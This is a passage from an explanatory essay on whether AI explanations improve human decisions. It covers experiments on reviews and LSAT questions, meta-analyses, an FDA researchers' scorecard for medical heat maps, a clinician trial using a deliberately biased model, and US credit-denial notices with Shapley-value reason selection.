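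Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, unassisted people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 per condition remained after screening. For the reviews, they paid a bonus to anyone who scored above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

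The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a feature attribution that highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. Some participants also saw highlights for the opposite answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT questions, the researchers found no automated method that gave reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote short arguments by hand, adapted from a test-preparation book.

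Teams of a person and an AI scored higher than either did alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not raise their scores. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer scored 88%, which is not a significant difference. Explanations that a person had chosen or written did no better.

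On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the loan officer's table. Average accuracy hid these opposite effects. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of those mistakes easy to spot and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of LSAT participants.

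The strength of the comparison group also matters. Of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews, seven fell in the half where its confidence was lower. People who saw a confidence score could therefore already tell where most of the mistakes were, which left little for an explanation to add. Highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure made people agree with it less but did not significantly improve their accuracy. On an LSAT question with four possible answers, a participant who rightly rejects the AI's choice still has to find the correct one.

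### Why easier measures mislead

Many studies only ask people whether an explanation is useful or test whether it helps them predict the model's output. Both measures would have been misleading in these experiments. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who got hand-picked highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group with highlights was not significantly more accurate. In the apartment study, transparency made the two-feature model much easier to simulate but did not improve people's own price estimates.

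Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the problem directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using photographs of 24 plates of food. In one experiment, participants learned how much fat was on each plate and predicted whether a simulated AI would put it above a certain percentage. Doshi-Velez and Kim would count this simplified task as human-grounded evaluation. In another experiment, different participants saw the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the fat was above that percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time.

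Participants in both experiments saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four other plates that the AI considered similar and one listing the main ingredients it had recognised. When people only had to predict the AI's decision, they preferred and trusted the example plates more. When they had to decide for themselves, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the example plates. A designer who followed people's preferences in the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that helped them less in spotting the AI's errors.

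Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because predicting the AI forces people to study its explanation. People making their own decisions can skim or skip the explanation, and often will, because careful thought takes effort. Close observation may also distort the result, since asking participants to think aloud during the real task seemed to make them think harder than they otherwise would.

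It is hard to test properly how well people can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. (This is Mohit Bansal; Gagan Bansal led the study of beer reviews.) The students looked at examples of a model's outputs, predicted its outputs on new inputs, went back to the same examples with explanations added, and predicted again. In a second version, they had to say how the output would change after someone edited the input. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, because otherwise students could score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.

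The researchers tested five explanation methods on film reviews and on census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single input, raised students' accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points from an average of about 71%. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known case raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. Only these two of the 20 changes the researchers tabulated were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The students had more practice by the second round, so these gains may overstate the benefit of the explanations. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

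*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark of this kind for language models, describes the same loophole. If a model usually answers correctly, an "explanation" that only gives good information about the question will help predict the answer, even if it contains nothing about how the model works. The benchmark therefore tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the explained examples. This makes it a better test of whether an explanation captures the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the explanation would help anyone make better decisions.

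### Pooled results up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader evidence than the two experiments with online workers, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

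An earlier meta-analysis, which *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises, pooled 44 studies from nine papers. It also found that people did better with an AI's output plus an explanation than with no AI, but not significantly better than with the output alone.

Relative skill mattered far more than explanations in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In classifying bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well also know when to overrule the AI.

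The effects behind these averages vary widely, and a non-significant result does not show that explanations never help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

### Language-model explanations since 2025

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems that highlighted words, displayed numbers or classified images. Language models can now write fluent arguments for an answer, including the kind that Bansal and colleagues had to write by hand. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but, in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was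 significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

This link is a reason to run experiments, but it doesn't show that explanations work. The studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, such as the task or the quality of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, with small checks by the researchers and by a model from another company. A language model's explanation often contains facts about the problem as well as reasons for the answer. Even if the link is causal, people may be benefiting from those facts without learning anything about when to trust the model.

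Controlled experiments from 2026 are better suited to separating these effects, and their results are mixed:

- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured accuracy in three steps. Participants scored 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation too. Their confidence rose even though the explanation added nothing to their accuracy. They also knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it. The sample was small, probably about 27 people to judge from the test statistics.
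- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong. Accuracy barely changed. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone. This breakdown was exploratory, but it closely matches what Bansal and colleagues found six years earlier.
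- *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit. Explanations in plain language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. People did not measurably lose their ability to overrule bad advice.

The last result is encouraging, but the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by agreeing with it more often. Suppose explanations led the loan officer to accept an extra ten percentage points of both the right and the wrong advice. She would gain eight correct decisions and lose two, so her appropriate reliance would rise by six points even though her judgement hadn't improved. The bank would benefit, but telling her that the model is usually right might achieve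 the same thing.

### When explanations help

Fok argues that explanations often fail because they don't let people verify the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it allows such verification, so describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. Suppose a model flags a loan application because the declared income is £30,000 but the attached payslips add up to £20,000. The officer can check within a minute whether the model is right. If the model instead attributes −15 points to income, she learns what lowered the score but not whether the applicant would repay the loan. She can't verify that when she makes the decision, and Fok says the same is true of most decision tasks, whatever the explanation method.

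The account fits several of the results above. Highlighted words in a beer review show what the AI picked out, but the reader still has to read the review to find out whether the AI missed a sarcastic last line. The example plates in the food study were easier to check. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could see the mistake by comparing the pictures. On LSAT questions, checking an argument takes nearly as much work as answering the question, and only 2% of the participants who mentioned using explanations said they used them to check the AI, compared with 17% for reviews.

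Defenders of explanation methods can reply that the experiments used the wrong tasks. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive without help, and an online worker has little reason to study an explanation for a few cents. This reply has some merit. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts such as doctors, and in *AutoAnalysis* online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Explanations may also have benefits besides accuracy. Among those who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of the beer-review participants and 32% of the book-review participants said the highlights helped them read faster.

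But Bansal and colleagues had already corrected the best-known fault in task choice, using an AI far better than the people it advised, and explanations still didn't help. If the remaining problem is that few tasks let people check an answer easily, that limits where explanations are worth using as well as how researchers should test them. The reply also doesn't explain the apartment results, because the bathroom coefficient was on the screen and anyone who thought about it could have seen why the model would overestimate the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

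Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves used the visible coefficients to work out where the model would fail, and designed the odd apartments accordingly. They had time to examine the whole model and were looking for its weaknesses, as a developer or auditor would be. The participants had to price one apartment after another, and the same coefficients mostly distracted them.

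## Medical imaging: a four-part assessment and a trial with clinicians

Clinicians should benefit more from explanations than online workers guessing apartment prices. If a model's heat map for a pneumonia diagnosis highlights the patient's spine, a doctor who knows that pneumonia affects the lungs has good reason to distrust the model. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed a way to assess such heat maps. A separate trial with several hundred clinicians tested whether heat maps protect doctors from being misled by a bad model.

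### The four criteria

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a scorecard to accompany any explanation feature in an imaging device. One part describes the method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The other part assesses the method on consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

The researchers tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. With synthetic images, they knew where each lesion was and could change the X-ray dose without exposing a patient to radiation. The model was a neural network trained to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breast tissue. It made no ranking errors on that task, so the researchers tested it on 5 mm lesions to produce some mistakes. They compared two kinds of heat map. Eigen CAM picks out the dominant patterns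 in the network's internal values, while Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each contributes to the prediction.

**Consistency** is whether the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly, for example because the patient moved. The software computes a heat map before and after the change and compares the two. It can average the squared differences between pixels, use a standard index of how alike two images look, or measure how far the highlighted regions A and B overlap:

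intersection over union = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

Two squares of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3. Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity of its heat maps fluctuated notably on all three measures, which they plot without listing the values. A radiologist could therefore see a different explanation for the same finding because the dose changed. However, one of their examples rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is not a slight change.

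**Plausibility** is whether the explanation matches what an expert would point to. The software measured the overlap between the hottest region of the map and the true lesion. Ablation CAM scored significantly higher than Eigen CAM, whose broader patterns often miss small lesions. Radiologists also look at the tissue around a lesion, so Lago and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to include those areas in the reference.

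Lago and colleagues use **fidelity** to mean faithfulness. They applied the randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, then blanked out the region each heat map highlighted most strongly and ran the model again. With Ablation CAM, the heat maps changed under randomisation and the model's accuracy fell after the blanking. With Eigen CAM, the model remained accurate after the blanking, which suggests that it did not need the highlighted region. They conclude that Ablation CAM is more faithful but acknowledge that accuracy can fall for other reasons.

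Their scoring also has a problem that the lender's letter illustrated earlier. In one of their examples of high fidelity, blanking out the hottest region changes the heat map a lot but leaves the prediction unchanged. The same result would give the map a low comprehensiveness score.

**Usefulness** is whether the explanation helps a clinician do the task. The explanation must be relevant to the clinical question and understandable to someone without AI expertise. Software can score the other three criteria on stored images, but usefulness depends on how a reader uses the map. Lago and colleagues therefore say that medical professionals must take part in the evaluation, for instance by doing the task with and without the explanation while researchers compare their accuracy or speed. They cite a study in which one detailed type of explanation made people take 140% longer. A redesign with interactive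 arrows cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

The case study gives a developer some reason to prefer Ablation CAM. It did not test usefulness, so it provides no evidence that radiologists would find more cancers with the method.

Lago and colleagues want developers to apply the criteria in the order above, so that cheap tests filter out poor explanations before experts spend time on them. This saves money, but testing plausibility before fidelity is risky. They describe a model that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. An accurate heat map would highlight the background, giving it high fidelity but low plausibility. A developer who followed the order strictly would discard the map at the plausibility stage and lose the evidence that the model is broken.

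### Standing with the regulator

All four researchers work at the FDA, but the framework is not FDA policy. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), carries a disclaimer to that effect. The framework also has no pass mark, so developers would have to set and justify thresholds for each application. The FDA's own recommendations for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), were still a non-binding draft in July 2026.

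Explanations can help determine whether US law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition for exemption, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software is intended to let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), works within the same statute. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so adding a heat map would not free a mammography system from regulation. But the condition rests on a testable assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for bad advice are in a position to reject it.

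### The trial

Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, ran such a test as an online survey across 13 US states. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. (AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* counts 572 participants, perhaps including people who did not finish.)

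Each clinician worked through nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician made separate judgements on pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases had no AI input and set a baseline. The next six came with AI predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

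Some of the predictions came from a standard model trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained this model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia.

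The explanations were heat maps over the X-rays. In the published examples, the standard model's heat map highlights clinically relevant parts of the lung, while the age model's highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team considered these flaws obvious and expected participants to notice them.

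| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

The biased predictions alone caused roughly one extra wrong judgement in every nine. Healthcare Dive reports that adding heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant and, even if real, is only about a fifth of the loss. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it, which means clinicians accepted false diagnoses. In the University of Michigan's example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have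 it, although the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

The trial has some limits. Nobody's health depended on the answers, and the participants were younger than average for their professions. Their job was to treat patients, and clinicians in other roles, perhaps radiologists, might understand a heat map better. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many may not have been looking for this kind of error. Training might help clinicians, as a warning about unusual apartments helped people in the price experiments, but this trial did not test it.

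### Which criterion would have predicted the result

Jabbour and colleagues did not score their heat maps on the four criteria, but the age model's maps would probably have been consistent, since a patient's bones look much the same after a small movement. They would also have had high fidelity if they reflected what the model used, but nobody could have detected the model's flaw from either score.

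Plausibility would have been very low, because the maps highlighted the wrong part of the body. That would have exposed the faulty model but not predicted what clinicians did. The researchers expected clinicians to reject the advice because the maps looked wrong. A program that compares each map with an outline of the lungs could have raised an alarm where many clinicians did not react.

Only a test of usefulness that included a bad model could have predicted the result. With the standard model, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with heat maps and 2.9 points without them, so a manufacturer that tested only that model might have reported a benefit of 1.5 points. The scorecard would have looked good, but the manufacturer would have learned nothing about how clinicians behave when the model fails. Lago and colleagues propose comparing performance with and without the explanation, but they do not require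 cases in which the model is wrong. They should, since one purpose of explanations is to help clinicians notice such cases.

A usefulness test could also include bad explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study of insulin dosing, shuffled the features and their stated contributions in ten cases without telling the doctors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but real clinical situation. If doctors make equally good decisions with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones is not helping them. Shuffling tests for a different failure from the one in the trial, where the maps were probably accurate and the model was bad.

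### Clinical studies since the trial

Newer evidence also mostly suggests that heat maps provide little benefit beyond the AI prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. This supports the trial's result for ordinary use, but the experiment did not include a deliberately biased model, so it did not test whether the maps protect clinicians against bad advice.

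The same review describes a more favourable result from a study in which 118 participants each saw one kind of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did significantly better than two feature-attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and the food experiments showed how such ratings can mislead. In another study, 97 clinicians said that GradCAM heat maps were easy to understand and trustworthy, but this was only a survey. The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including these three.

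The evidence is even more limited for mammography. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* searched the literature from 2015 to January 2026 and found only 14 eligible studies. Five evaluated their explanations only at the lowest, qualitative tier.

Doctors can now also get written explanations from language models. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier research mainly checked whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected how their explanations influence doctors. Tests of that influence would also need to include cases where the model's advice is wrong.

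### Validation or explanation

Two years before the trial, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors trustworthy reasons for decisions about individual patients. They wanted hospitals to demand rigorous validation instead, which means measuring a model's performance on patients it has not seen, including patients from other hospitals. With a well-validated model, a doctor knows how often it is right about patients like hers, even if she does not know why it flagged a particular patient.

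The trial supports their central point. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output but not which feature there mattered, so the clinician has to interpret it herself. Testing the age model on patients over 80 without pneumonia would have exposed its bias immediately, without anyone having to interpret a heat map.

A 2024 experiment on strep throat also supports them, despite its title. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that AI advice helped participants detect more infections than a standard clinical rule did. But one group saw the AI's performance figures and the other two saw explanations, and all three detected between 60% and 62% of infections. Performance figures therefore seem to have helped participants detect infections as much as explanations did.

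Ethicists disagree about whether AI decision support in healthcare must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found 27 papers arguing that such systems can be ethically acceptable without explainability and 17 arguing that they cannot. A major argument for accepting them is that requiring explanations from AI is a double standard, since doctors' own judgements are often opaque too. This is a good argument against banning every unexplained model, but a weaker reason not to want explanations, because a doctor can at least answer questions about her judgement.

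*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) also records how defenders of explanation answer the complaint that explanations oversimplify. They argue that the ideal gas law is an idealisation too, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. The analogy does not show that a heat map helps a doctor in the same way.

Cinà and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* but grant that some of the critics' concerns are valid. I think the best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues would be that validation is only as good as the diagnoses it treats as correct. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn that women are at lower risk. If a hospital then validated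 the model against records with the same bias, the model's mistakes would count as correct. An explanation showing that the model used sex would give the developer a reason to question the records.

A heat map might not reveal this, since a model that underrates women's risk could still highlight the heart. The developer could check more directly by probing the network for information about sex, or by changing the recorded sex if the model uses it as an input. The developer would then need better diagnoses for a sample of women to find out how many cases the model misses.

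## Credit denials in the United States: explanations as legal reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its reasons in a letter called an adverse action notice. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The requirement also applies to lenders that use machine learning, so they need a method that turns a model's output into a short list of reasons.

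### Who has to give reasons, and what counts as one

The duty covers refusals, some unfavourable changes to existing accounts, and refusals to raise a credit limit. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official interpretation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The lender can either give its reasons then or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

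The lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for its decision, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. It may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment, as with the CFPB's example of the age of her car. The rules set no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently.

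Shanklin and colleagues read these rules as a legal requirement of faithfulness, which extends to how the lender reached its decision. If a lender scores each application and then has an officer review those that pass, an applicant who fails the scoring stage must be given reasons from the score. An applicant whom the officer refuses must be given reasons from the officer's review, even if the score used the same facts. A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on file must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

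A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice when a lender refuses someone partly or wholly because of a credit report. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists this notice among the requirements it reviews. The lender must also disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB warns that these factors don't satisfy ECOA. ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision, which may depend on more than the credit score. A refused applicant can therefore receive two different but correct lists of reasons in one letter.

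### Three purposes that pull apart

Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues quote the legislative history, according to which lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. This works only if the stated reasons are the real ones, since a lender could otherwise refuse someone because of her religion and blame her income. It also works mainly against deliberate discrimination, because a single notice can't show that a seemingly neutral factor, such as the age of a car, excludes one ethnic group more than others.

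The other two purposes are to teach applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve, and to let them correct errors in their records. Both require more than an accurate reason. "Length of residence" may be a faithful reason, but the applicant can't tell from it whether she needs to wait six months or six years. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed would show her, but Regulation B does not require them. Still, even the name of a factor can prompt her to check an entry and find that the credit bureau has mixed up her file with someone else's.

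### The law since 2025

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant even if its model is too complex for anyone to identify them. In effect, lenders should not use such models for these decisions.

The CFPB provides a sample notice on which lenders tick reasons such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided". In its next circular, in 2023, it told lenders that ticking a box is not enough if the box doesn't specifically and accurately identify the principal reason. If a model relied on the age of an applicant's car, the lender couldn't tick the box about credit references just because it was the nearest one.

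The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew the same day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three reasons for the whole batch: the agency now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces compliance costs, it is cutting back its enforcement, and it doesn't think reliance on the documents justifies keeping them. The notice doesn't criticize the two circulars specifically, and it says the withdrawal may not be final.

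The duty did not change, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons in 2026 is still breaking the law, and the official interpretation still requires reasons that describe the factors actually scored. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that complexity is no excuse.

In April 2026 the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, amended Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB removed the test for disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group without any intent to discriminate, and now takes the position that ECOA does not recognise liability on this ground. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as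 the effective date and notes that the agency adopted its proposal despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule did not change the notification rules, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the subjects Regulation B covers.

Applicants keep their right to reasons under these changes. In Bovens's terms, the lender must still explain itself, but the forum is less likely to impose consequences. The CFPB has said that it will not prioritise action against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance while its review continues. It notes that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers, so a lender may still face action from one of them. But if a lender's notices revealed that a neutral factor was excluding one group, the CFPB would no longer treat that effect as a violation of ECOA.

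Regulators will also receive less data on why lenders deny credit. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed a separate rule that requires lenders to report data on small-business loans, and it removed the reasons for denial from that data. A business that is denied a loan can still learn why, but no one will be able to use this dataset to compare the reasons lenders give to different kinds of business.

### Testing the software that finds reasons

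Companies sell lenders software that they say identifies what drove a model's decision. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests financial technology, and researchers at Stanford's business school evaluated such tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes the full study, which first appeared in 2022. Seven companies applied their products to the same set of underwriting models, and the research team added open-source tools, including SHAP and LIME.

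The team built four models from US credit-bureau records for 2009 to 2017. The two simpler ones were a logistic regression, which works much like a traditional scorecard, and a small neural network that used only a few features. The others were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network that used hundreds of features. Four of the companies also trained their own models on the same data.

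The researchers judged the tools on three criteria:

- **Fidelity** is whether a tool reliably identifies features that relate to the model's predictions or decisions. This is close to faithfulness.
- **Consistency** is whether different tools identify the same drivers. In the medical scorecard, the same word meant that a heat map stays stable when the image changes slightly.
- **Usability** is whether the information lets someone do a particular job, such as helping a refused applicant improve her chances or helping a lender comply with the law.

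They applied the criteria to three legal tasks. Lenders have to give reasons for refusals, they have had to check for disparate impact and look for fairer models, and they have to manage the risk that a model stops working when the economy changes. Some tools produced relevant information for every task, but none did best on all three. A lender therefore can't assume that the tool that writes the best notices will also find the causes of unfairness.

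Consistency is the weakest of the three as evidence. Two tools that use Shapley values with the same substitute values may agree because they share assumptions, and both could be wrong about what matters to the applicant. Disagreement is more informative because it at least shows the lender that the reasons depend on the choice of tool.

The fairness task offers the clearest lesson about usability. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which companies listed the ten features that contributed most to disparities between groups. Some then took the obvious step of recommending that lenders drop the features most related to the disparities. The researchers retrained the models and measured fairness and accuracy with standard industry metrics. The fairness metrics included the adverse impact ratio, which compares the approval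 rates of two groups. For accuracy, the researchers measured how well the model ranked borrowers who repaid above those who did not.

Dropping the features made the models considerably less accurate and did not significantly improve fairness. One likely reason for the lack of significant improvement is that a model can reconstruct much of a missing feature from correlated features. If a lender removes the postcode, for example, the remaining features may still reveal roughly where an applicant lives.

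Automated searches did much better. In the method that the research team built, the software trained the model to maximise

predictive performance − λ × disparity between groups

where λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for fairness. Raising λ step by step produces a menu of models, from which the lender can choose. This method and the other automated ones found fairer models, and their improvements carried over to new data with a different mix of applicants. No single one was best for every model and every measure of fairness.

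Correctly identifying what drove a disparity was thus a poor guide to removing it, and a method that gave no explanation worked better. This result is limited because the researchers tested only a few recommendations to drop features, and because the credit bureau had masked some feature descriptions, which kept the companies from fully using their knowledge of lending. A developer who knew exactly what each feature measured might have used the list better.

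### How one bank's researchers choose the reasons

An adverse action notice has room for only a few reasons, so a lender needs a rule for choosing them. Shanklin and colleagues examine one from Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
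2. Choose a reference profile, meaning a set of values that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the gap between the reference's risk score and the applicant's among the factors. The reference profile supplies the substitute values.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The risk score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will not repay. The lender denies her credit if the score is above a cut-off.

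Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. The applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation (she uses much of her available credit). Together these add 4 to her score, but either one alone would add nothing. Her delinquencies (overdue payments) add 3, and recent inquiries by other lenders add 2.5. In half of the possible orders for adding the factors, the short history comes before the high utilisation and adds nothing. In the other half it comes after and adds 4. Its Shapley value is therefore the average, 2, and utilisation has the same value.

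| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquencies | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquencies and inquiries. But correcting utilisation alone would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If her score is 3.5 above the cut-off and the credit bureau has misreported her utilisation, fixing that one entry would get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

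The Shapley values here are exact, so computing them more accurately would not help. A notice that named all four factors would avoid the problem, but a model with hundreds of features may have many more candidate factors than a notice can list.

### The case for dividing joint effects

A lender could instead rank factors by the right-hand column and name those whose correction would help most on its own. Shanklin and colleagues explain that this is not clearly better, because dividing a joint effect, as the Shapley method does, prevents the lender from counting it in full twice. In the example, the alternative would name short history and utilisation, but they share a single effect, so correcting both would lower the score by only 4. Correcting the two factors that the Shapley method names would lower it by 5.5. An applicant who can correct two things would do best to fix her utilisation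 and her delinquencies, which would lower the score by 7, but neither ranking names that pair.

Shanklin and colleagues also show that the bank's procedure has a faithfulness score built into it. Take a notice N with k reasons, replace a random group of factors D with the reference's values, and record how far the risk score falls. The faithfulness of the notice is

Corr_D [ s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k ]

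where the second term is the share of the named reasons that fall in the group. A notice scores well if replacing more of its reasons tends to lower the risk score more. With the right weights on the groups, this ranks notices of equal length exactly as the Shapley values do. For the applicant above, the scores work out as follows.

| Two reasons in the notice | Sum of Shapley values | Correlation | Fall in risk score if both are corrected |
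|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquencies and inquiries | 5.5 | **0.69** | 5.5 |
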